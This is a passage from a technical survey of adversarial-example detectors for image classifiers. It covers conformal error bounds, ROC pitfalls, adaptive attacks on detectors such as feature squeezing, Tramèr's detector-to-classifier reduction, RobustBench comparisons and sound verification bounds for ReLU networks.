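The same ranking argument can bound misses if future positives resemble those in the calibration sample. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses this kind of calibration to control the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. The assumption is easier to justify for fires, which do not change their appearance in response to the alarm, than for adversarial examples, because attackers can choose the images the detector handles worst.

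A tester can still estimate the miss rate for attacks drawn at random from a fixed source. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no miss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a miss therefore support a miss rate below about 3%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. A tester would need three billion trials without a miss to support a rate below one in a billion, which is roughly the failure rate required in aviation. Medical researchers use this "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, to bound the rate of side effects that nobody in a clinical trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing no events does not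 show that a treatment is harmless.

VoteAlign caught every successful attack in Wan and Yang's EuroSAT test. The attacks started from 256 images, so the result cannot show that the miss rate is below about 1.2%, even for that attack on those images. It also cannot be used to estimate the miss rate for a different attack, since a detector's results can differ between attacks, as TTP's did between AutoAttack and APGD-DLR. Wan and Yang's own bound on misses therefore depends on an independent audit with attacks and on a limit to how far later attacks differ from the audited ones.

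A low average miss rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a detector misses 1% of randomly drawn attacks, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it.

A bound that holds for every attack must limit the score of the most evasive image within the budget. This requires a mathematical limit on how much changing the pixels can change the score, which no sample of attacks can establish. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) lists several conformal methods that add such a limit, some by constraining the network and others by averaging over random noise.

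### Which error recent guarantees control

Most distribution-free guarantees published for detectors in 2026 concern false alarms. *RPP* (2026) detects inputs poisoned in a backdoor attack, and *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates language-model classifiers that detect phishing. Both calibrate on harmless examples only. *RPP* states its bound for a given calibration sample, but the Beta distribution above implies that such a bound can hold only on average over calibration samples.

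Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, bound the probability that an image passes their check and one of six mild operations, including rotation, blur and added noise, still flips its predicted label. They prove that a change to an image can flip the label only if the original margin is at most √2 times the L2 length of the resulting change in the class scores. They measure the largest score change that the six operations cause on each calibration image, and use the conformal ranking rule to set a threshold. An image passes if its margin exceeds the threshold. The probability of both a pass and a flip is at most a chosen level β, and the observed rate stayed within this bound in all 84 runs.

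Kalita and Singh call this a certificate, but it covers only those six operations, not every change within a budget, so an attacker can use a change it doesn't cover. It also limits the share of all images that both pass and flip, not the share of passing images that flip. If β is 5% and only 10% of images pass, up to half of those could flip.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably rejects every adversarial example within an L2 budget, though it also raises some false alarms. The guarantee comes from a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, rather than from tests on a sample of attacks.

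| Work | What it bounds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and Yang | False alarms, for all but a share δ of calibration samples | Independent calibration images from the same source as future clean images |
| *RPP* | False alarms, at α + 1/(n + 1) | Independent harmless calibration data from the same source |
| *ConformalGuard* | False alarms on legitimate inputs | Exchangeability |
| Balachandran | False alarms under drift, without labels | Unwanted inputs differ sufficiently from clean ones |
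| Kalita and Singh | Passing images whose label flips under six mild operations | Exchangeability |
| *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* | Misses | Attacker stays within the L2 budget |

### What ROC curves and AUC hide

A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Feature squeezing has an AUC of 94.24% on ImageNet, but most of that area comes from false-alarm rates too high for any operator to accept.

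A detector with a higher AUC can perform worse at low false-alarm rates. For example, a detector that catches no attacks at false-alarm rates below 1% and every attack from 1% upward has an AUC of 99%. A second detector catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms, and its detection rate rises linearly to 100% as the false-alarm rate rises to 100%, which gives it an AUC of 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first detector catches no attacks and the second catches about 90% of them.

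Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. They say accuracy alone is not enough, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if all its errors are misses but useless if many are false alarms. Wan and Yang compute the area under the curve only up to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and rescale it so that a perfect detector scores 1. VoteAlign averaged 0.997 on this measure over ten training runs.

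Even a full curve doesn't address how to choose a threshold in advance. Reading off the detection rate at 5% false alarms means choosing the threshold using the test images, whereas Xu and colleagues fixed theirs beforehand and got a false alarm rate of 8.33%. Each curve also applies only to one mix of attacks. In Kalita and Singh's tests with PGD at a budget of 2/255, using low softmax confidence to flag attacks gave an AUC of 37%, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. A score based on how stable the prediction was under mild changes reached 83%. They found that an attacker who also optimises for stability can evade this score, but with far fewer successful attacks.

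### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are genuine depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a system receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 85% detection rate. It flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 clean images and 85 of the adversarial ones, so only about one alarm in 590 is genuine. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same images.

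The table repeats the calculation with measured rates. For Wan and Yang's tests, the feature squeezing figures are for AutoAttack, and the VoteAlign figures are for APGD-DLR, the hardest attack they tried.

| Detector | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues | 83,292 | 86 | 14 | 0.1% |
| Feature squeezing, Wan and Yang | 790 | 37 | 63 | 4.5% |
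| VoteAlign, Wan and Yang | 270 | 99 | 1 | 27% |

The stricter threshold cuts feature squeezing's false alarms by a factor of about 100, but most of the attacks go undetected. Even VoteAlign raises nearly three false alarms for every attack it catches.

Operators can also control the share of false alarms among the flagged images. Bates and colleagues turn each score into a conformal p-value by adding one to the number of calibration scores at least as high, then dividing by n + 1. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of m images. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k images with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged images are clean. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that most existing methods control only this average,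 so the share in a particular batch can be higher.

When attacks are rare, the procedure requires many clean calibration images. To flag about 100 images in a million with α = 5%, it needs p-values of about 0.000005. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images, so the operator would have to collect about 200,000 of them.

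## Testing whether a detection claim holds

A detector that catches 98% of fixed attacks may catch hardly any from an attacker who knows how it works. There are two ways to check a claimed detection rate. One is an adaptive evaluation, which attacks the detector directly and takes skill. The other is to compare the claim with the results robust classifiers have achieved, which takes only a little arithmetic. The comparison works because a detector that withstood every attack within some budget could be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within half that budget.

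### What an adaptive attack optimises

An ordinary attack looks for an image that is close to the original and gets the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner write this as a search for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 length of the change. The term ℓ gets smaller as the wrong class pulls ahead of the others, and the constant c sets how much that counts. An adaptive attack adds a term that gets smaller as the image looks less suspicious to the detector:

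‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′))

An attack succeeds if it finds an image near the original that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. Evaluators report how often attacks succeed and how much larger the change to the image has to be than on an unprotected network. The size matters because a detector is still somewhat useful if it forces attackers to make changes that a person would notice.

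Choosing the extra term is the hard part. Some detectors contain steps such as rounding, whose output stays constant under small changes, so the search has no slope to follow, and others add randomness. A poor choice can make a weak detector look strong. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout) and flags an image if the predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack. They found that their formula for the extra term suited the search badly, replaced it, and defeated the detector.

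A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence is weak at the size of change it used, but a failed one is only weak evidence of robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

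### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against up to three attackers each: an oblivious one that doesn't know about the detector, a white-box one that has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and a black-box one that practises on a copy. Any useful detector should stop the oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner ran the black-box attack only when the oblivious attack failed and the white-box attack succeeded. The attacker doesn't need a copy if the oblivious attack works, and the black-box attack will fail if the white-box attack fails.

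Carlini and Wagner consider a detector defeated when it does no better than chance. They assume a defender who tolerates false alarms on 50% of clean images, and they build attacks that the detector catches only 50% of the time, which are the same rates as tossing a coin for each image. No real defender could accept so many false alarms, and a real attacker might be content with far fewer successes, so an attack could fall well short of this criterion and still make a detector useless.

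All ten detectors failed. Six were much less effective than their designers believed even against the oblivious attacker, because the designers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks. Metzen and colleagues, for example, had trained a network to spot adversarial examples from the activity in the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples. Against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. The white-box attacker evaded it with a mean L2 change of 0.227, compared with 0.169 on an unprotected network, and the images still looked the same as the originals.

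Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, this caught 98.5% of the oblivious attacker's CW examples. The white-box attacker still succeeded on every image, and the mean change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. For the black-box test, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker one half of the training data and the defender the other half. Examples built on the attacker's copy of the network fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and needed only 4% more change.

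The defenses that did best on MNIST forced attackers to make larger changes to images but did not prevent attacks. Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether an image's activations in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images with the same label. On MNIST, it raised the mean change from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. It did not work on CIFAR-10, because it rated four out of five adversarial examples as more typical than the images they came from.

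MNIST also misled Hendrycks and Gimpel. Their detector uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Adversarial digits contained much more of the last patterns than clean digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the picture, which is almost always perfectly black in clean MNIST digits but not in attacked ones. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it does not exist on CIFAR-10.

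### The dispute over feature squeezing

Feature squeezing was not among the ten. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked an early version that used only bit-depth reduction and median smoothing, and scored an image by the largest L1 distance between any two of the three predictions. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the detector. The attack searched for the smallest change that worked, with no limit on its size. It succeeded on every image in all the cases below.

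| Defence | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Mean L2 change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing alone (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both squeezers (2 × 2 median) | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave no protection, although it had worked best against fixed L0 attacks. The attacker's changes were about three times as large against the combined detector as against an unprotected network, but He and colleagues still found them imperceptible on CIFAR-10. The detector even scored the attacked CIFAR-10 images as cleaner than the originals, with a mean of 0.168 against 0.225.

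He et al. tested whether combining weak detectors produces a strong one. They combined three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner had tested, including Metzen's and Feinman's, and flagged an image if any of the three did. The mean change an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason is that an image built to evade one detector often evades the others. Examples made against Metzen's detector got past Feinman's 92% of the time.

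Xu and colleagues ran attack code from He and colleagues on the final version of their own MNIST detector, which has a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. They could not test the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors because they had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack could use. They also tried a countermeasure that draws the 1-bit filter's cutoff at random from a normal distribution centered on the usual 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

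| Detector and attack | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed squeezers, unlimited change | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed squeezers, change clipped to L∞ 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, unlimited change | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack adapted to it, unlimited change | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues argue that the figures for unlimited change are a poor measure of robustness. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit can draw a different digit. The successful untargeted examples had a mean L∞ change of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many looked obviously wrong. With changes clipped to 0.3, a limit used in many MNIST papers, the attack almost never worked.

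The objection is fair when a success rate is reported without a limit on the size of the change, but the 1% is weak evidence too. The attack searched for a change with a small L2 length, and Xu and colleagues clipped whatever exceeded 0.3 afterwards. Clipping can easily ruin an attack that ignored the limit. An attack that kept to the limit throughout might do much better, so 1% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

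The filter's design gives an independent reason to believe that the MNIST detector resists changes of 0.3. Changes of that size rarely move an MNIST pixel across the 1-bit filter's cutoff, so the prediction on the squeezed image should hardly change, and a wrong prediction on the unsqueezed image will differ from it and raise an alarm. This argument depends on the images being black and white. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors keep 5 bits per colour channel, and small changes get through.

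The random cutoff helped much less once the attacker took it into account. The untargeted success rate was 17.0% for an attacker who did not know about the randomness, but it went back up to 46.5% when Xu and colleagues optimised the attack against three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6). When the attack targeted the least likely class, its success rate ended higher than against the fixed filter. On balance, randomness still made the attack harder, as the changes to the images grew and many became unrecognisable.

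### Later tests of feature squeezing

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, bypassed the detector without an adaptive attack. They increased the strength of fixed attacks against the same networks, joint detectors and thresholds that Xu and colleagues had used. The CW attack has a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class must win, which Xu and colleagues had set to 10. With a large enough margin, the wrong class can stay ahead after squeezing, so the predictions on the original and squeezed inputs agree and the detector doesn't flag the input.

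On MNIST, the untargeted CW attack never evaded the detector at a setting of 10, but evaded it 87% of the time at 40. The changes were large, with a mean L∞ of 0.83, so the objection about unrecognisable digits still partly applies. It applies much less to CIFAR-10, where the untargeted attack succeeded 32% of the time even at a setting of 10, with a mean L∞ change of 0.033, close to the common budget of 8/255. At 50 it succeeded 96% of the time, with a mean of 0.130. BIM reached 100% with a mean of 0.070, or about 18/255. Sharma and Chen describe the distortion in their CIFAR-10 examples as minimal.

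*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) closed the gap that Xu and colleagues had left for colour images a year earlier. It reports an adaptive attack on the recommended joint squeezers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including non-local means. The attack targeted randomly chosen wrong classes, and its success rate was around 100% in most cases. The paper's explanation is that the underlying network has had no adversarial training, so nothing protects it once the attacker can compute gradients with the squeezers in place.

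Feature squeezing has done less well on other images, even against fixed attacks. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compares it with other detectors and rates it effective on MNIST but medium to poor elsewhere. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it caught 47.5% of the FGSM examples with changes of 8 brightness steps, at a false-alarm rate of 5.1%.

These results show that the original detection rates for colour images largely do not hold. On MNIST, the detector may well be hard to evade within an L∞ budget of 0.3, but none of these experiments establishes a detection rate.

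### Turning a detector into a classifier

Most new detectors have no such history of attacks. Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* offers a way to judge a claim before anyone has attacked the detector. Its main theorem shows that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, though the classifier is very slow.

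In the theorem, a detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it returns the right class for x itself and, for every image within ε of x, returns either the right class or "reject". A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust on x at distance ε/2 only if it returns the right class for every image within ε/2 of x.

The new classifier runs the detector on a possibly attacked image x̂ and, if the detector returns a class, returns the same class. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's class for that image. If no such image exists, it guesses.

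To see why this works, take any clean image x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and any x̂ within ε/2 of x.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the class it returns is right, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something. The clean image x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts x.
3. The search may come upon some other accepted image x′ first. This image is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance and did not reject x′, so the class it returned for x′ is right.

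The classifier therefore returns the right class in every case. It is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε, so its worst-case error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. Its error on clean images is also no higher than the detector's, because it returns the detector's answer whenever the detector gives one.

For example, suppose the budget is 8/255 and the detector rejects an image that an attacker has moved by 4 brightness steps. The search might find an accepted image 3 steps from the rejected one. That image is at most 7 steps from the original, which is within the detector's budget of 8, so its label is correct.

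Error-correcting codes use the same idea. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. The receiver can also correct a single flipped bit. For example, 010 is one flip from 000 and two from 111, so the sender probably meant 000. In general, a code that can detect d errors can correct d/2. In Tramèr's construction, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and a rejected image to an invalid one, and the classifier recovers the label by searching nearby for an image that the detector accepts.

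The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, including all the commonly used norms. It does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker replaces one connected area of the image, because the usual measure of patch size does not obey the inequality. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε.

Nobody can run this classifier in practice, because it must search every image in a ball around x̂, which is intractable for a deep network. A detector could therefore be excellent even though no practical classifier matches it. Tramèr replies that computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, but fails on new ones. Theoretical work also suggests that robustness requires more data.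 The construction uses no more training data than the detector did, and its extra computation happens only when it classifies an image. Tramèr grants that this argument is not a proof, so a detection claim that implies a record-breaking classifier is suspect but not refuted.

### Comparing claims with the best classifiers

To apply the theorem, one needs the detector's worst-case error, which few papers report. Tramèr bounds it by adding up three published rates:

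worst-case error ≤ false-alarm rate + miss rate + clean error

An image counts as a failure if the detector flags the clean version, the detector passes a misclassified attacked version, or the classifier gets the clean version wrong. Adding the three rates counts some images more than once, so the detector's implied accuracy may be higher than the bound. The method cannot be applied to papers that report only an AUC, because it needs both of the detector's error rates at the same threshold.

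A detector by Raghuram and colleagues illustrates the calculation. On CIFAR-10, with L2 changes of up to 4.0, the detector had a clean error of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. These add up to at most 44%, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56%. By the theorem, there would then be a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against changes of up to 2.0, where the best known classifier had 10%.

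Raghuram and colleagues had measured those rates with an adaptive attack, so the comparison can also reveal when an adaptive attack was too weak. Their MNIST result is even harder to believe because it allowed L2 changes of 8.9, more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace the image with a genuine example of another class, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

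Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows eight of them, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and by Grosse, Yin, Miller, Roth, Lee, Jha and Xu, each with colleagues. The claimed accuracies are lower bounds.

| Detector | Images, norm and budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
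| Grosse | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Jha | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Only the claims for the detectors by Roth and Jha stayed below the record, and those claims could still be false. The figures for the best classifiers come from attacks, so the true records may be lower, which would make the other claims look even less likely.

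Feature squeezing has an accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 budget of 1.0 only if its three error rates add up to no more than 33%. If its error rates stayed that low against every attack, the detector would yield a classifier with at least 67% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, 13 percentage points above the best one known at the time.

The 67% may be too high. The detector's overall rates on ImageNet, 8.33% false alarms and 14.06% misses, add up to 22.4%, so 67% accuracy would require a clean error of only 10.6%. The best ImageNet accuracy that Bunzel lists up to 2018 is 80.62%, an error of 19.4%. With that error, the accuracy comes to 58%, just four points above the best classifier. The 67% may come from a narrower set of attacks or a more lenient count of clean errors. Either way, feature squeezing is one of the less striking cases in the survey.

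Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. Xu and colleagues said explicitly that their rates were for static attacks, and the theorem does not contradict a claim limited in that way. The theorem shows how much someone would have to believe to extend those rates to every attack, but it does not produce an adversarial example that would prove the detector wrong.

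Certified defenses are useful for checking this reasoning because their robustness is proved, so it can't be overstated by testing against weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector at twice the perturbation budget. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at L∞ 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%. Being able to reject inputs therefore let the detector handle about twice the budget at similar accuracy, as the theorem predicts.

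### The comparison in 2026

The test needs recent figures because its result depends on the current record. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, evaluates them with AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks where AutoAttack may have overestimated a network's robustness. Bunzel's compilation gives the leading entries as of July 2026. The table includes CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, and adds the budget at which a detector's claim becomes comparable.

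| Images and norm | Classifier budget | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Comparable detector budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 16/255 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8/255 |

MeanSparse, a method from 2024, leads all four rankings, and no network on the list is from a later year. The leading networks are more robust than ordinary ones but less accurate on clean inputs. On ImageNet, the most robust network's clean accuracy is 12.2 percentage points below that of the best ordinary network, which helps explain why detectors that leave the classifier unchanged remain appealing.

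Accuracy under attack can only fall as the budget grows, so each figure in the table also limits what the listed classifiers could achieve at any larger budget. At least five of the twelve suspicious claims still imply accuracies above these limits. Lee's detector implies 81% at L∞ 10/255, and a detector by Li and colleagues implies 80% at 13/255, but no listed classifier can exceed 75.28% at either budget. Yin's implies 90% at L2 0.85, against a limit of 87.28%. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's implies 76% at 5/255, against a limit of 62.12%. Ma and Liu's implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is more than any of the 98 networks in the L∞ ranking achieves on clean images.

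The claim for feature squeezing implied a breakthrough when Tramèr made the comparison, but it may describe an ordinary classifier today. RobustBench has no ImageNet ranking for L2 budgets, and a result for L∞ changes of 4/255 doesn't bound accuracy under L2 changes of 0.5, which can alter a single pixel much more. But the leading ImageNet network classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly, so it could conceivably still classify 67% correctly under such small L2 changes.

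The same arithmetic applies to new detectors. VoteAlign missed at most 0.52% of the successful examples from any attack in its ImageNet test, with L∞ changes of up to 3/255, and flagged 0.027% of clean images. If those rates held for every attack, they would yield a classifier that loses less than 0.6 percentage points of its clean accuracy at 1.5/255. The most robust ImageNet classifier loses 16.7 points at 4/255. The perturbation sizes differ, so these figures do not contradict each other, but the gap suggests that a claim about all attacks would be much stronger than the measured result.

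## Computing a sound over-approximation

To certify a prediction, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over each rival class that holds for every input within the budget. For a network with ten classes, the verifier computes nine bounds. If all of them are positive, every margin is positive throughout the budget, and the prediction is certified.

Designers can trade accuracy for speed when computing the bounds, because a bound that is too low can never certify an unsafe prediction.

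A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this trade goes. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and each neuron applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 1

The margin m is the score h₁ of one class minus the score h₂ + 1 of a rival. At the clean input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and the margin is 1. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can set each input to any value from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The calculations below assume ε is less than 1.

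### The exact minimum and why it is hard to find

The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 − 2ε, which is positive, so the first neuron is always on and h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere from −2ε to 2ε, so the second neuron may be on or off. Researchers call such a neuron unstable. To find the exact minimum, one has to consider both cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 1. The smallest value is 2(1 − ε) − 1 = 1 − 2ε.
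- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is also never below 1 − 2ε.

The smallest margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, so the prediction is safe for every budget ε below 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can reach the input (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.

Within each case the network is linear and easy to minimise, but the number of cases can double with every unstable neuron. Thirty unstable neurons allow up to about a billion cases, and the outputs from all of them together form a non-convex set.

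Exact verifiers often pass these cases to a solver as yes-or-no variables. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, describe the usual encoding. If an unstable neuron has input z and output a, and M is at least as large as |z| can get, the constraints are

a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ z + M(1 − q), a ≤ Mq, with q equal to 0 or 1.

Setting q = 1 forces a = z, and setting q = 0 forces a = 0. The three researchers show that some neurons in the last hidden layer do not need a binary variable like q. If a neuron adds to the margin, a solver minimising the margin will push the neuron's output down to the larger of z and 0, which is the correct value. Only neurons that subtract from the margin, like h₂, need a variable. When the solver maximises the margin, the neurons that add to it need one instead, so computing both bounds takes half as many variables in total. The researchers also prove that earlier layers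 allow no such saving unless P = NP.

Exact methods therefore remain slow. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest input change that fools a network of 300 neurons.

### Two cheaper bounds

Interval propagation records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron and passes these ranges from layer to layer. In the example, h₁ lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2ε. The lowest margin combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂:

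m ≥ (2 − 2ε) − 2ε − 1 = 1 − 4ε

This is lower than the true minimum because the two values cannot occur at the same input. The first neuron reaches 2 − 2ε only at (1 − ε, 1 − ε), where h₂ is 0. The second reaches 2ε only at (1 + ε, 1 − ε), where h₁ is 2.

The triangle relaxation gives a better bound because it keeps some of the connection between h₂ and the inputs. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive. The graph of its output a is a line with a bend at 0, and the smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle with the edges

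a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The last edge is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. For h₂, ℓ is −2ε and u is 2ε, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Substituting this into the margin gives

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − ε − 1 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1 − ε

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 1 − ε, where it equals 1 − 3ε. Because the inputs are equal there, the actual h₂ is 0, but the triangle allows values up to ε. This difference accounts for the whole gap between 1 − 3ε and the exact minimum.

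| Budget | Intervals (1 − 4ε) | Triangle (1 − 3ε) | Exact (1 − 2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ε = 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The prediction is safe at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3 the triangle relaxation and the exact method certify it, but intervals do not, so a system that flagged every input it could not certify with intervals would raise a false alarm on this clean input. At 0.4 only the exact method certifies it, so a system using the triangle relaxation would raise a false alarm too. Once the budget reaches 0.5, an attack is possible and none of the three methods certifies the input.

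### Why the bounds stay valid through many layers

A deep network repeats these steps dozens of times, but a proof of soundness needs to examine only one layer at a time. Suppose the verifier starts with a set S₀ that contains every permitted input. For each layer k, which computes a function fₖ, it constructs a set Sₖ that contains fₖ(s) for every s in Sₖ₋₁. Then Sₖ contains everything the real network can produce at layer k. The proof is by induction:

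1. The statement holds for S₀, which contains every permitted input by construction.
2. Suppose it holds for layer k − 1. Take any permitted input and let s be what the network produces from it at layer k − 1. Then s is in Sₖ₋₁, so fₖ(s), which is what the network produces at layer k, is in Sₖ.

The final set therefore contains every output the network can produce from the permitted inputs. If every margin is positive throughout that set, the margins are also positive for all the real outputs, which completes the proof.

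A designer thus has to check only that the rule for each type of layer never leaves out a possible output. This check is quick for the triangle relaxation. The output max(z, 0) is never below 0 or z, which justifies the two lower edges. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, which justifies the upper edge. The range from ℓ to u must also be valid, and the verifier computes it from the previous set.

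The proof doesn't limit how much larger Sₖ can be than the real set. Impossible values that enter at one layer become inputs to the next, so enclosures tend to get looser with depth. Wong and Kolter demonstrated this on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Its first output stayed between 1.81 and 1.85, but propagating simple ranges through the layers bounded it only between −11.68 and 13.47. Their own enclosure, which uses triangles, was close to the real set.

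### Zonotopes and abstract interpretation

Interval propagation is the simplest case of abstract interpretation, a technique first developed to analyse ordinary programs. The designer chooses a family of simple shapes and, for each operation, writes a rule that takes a shape and returns another containing everything the operation can produce from it. With intervals the shapes are boxes, which cannot express any dependence between neurons.

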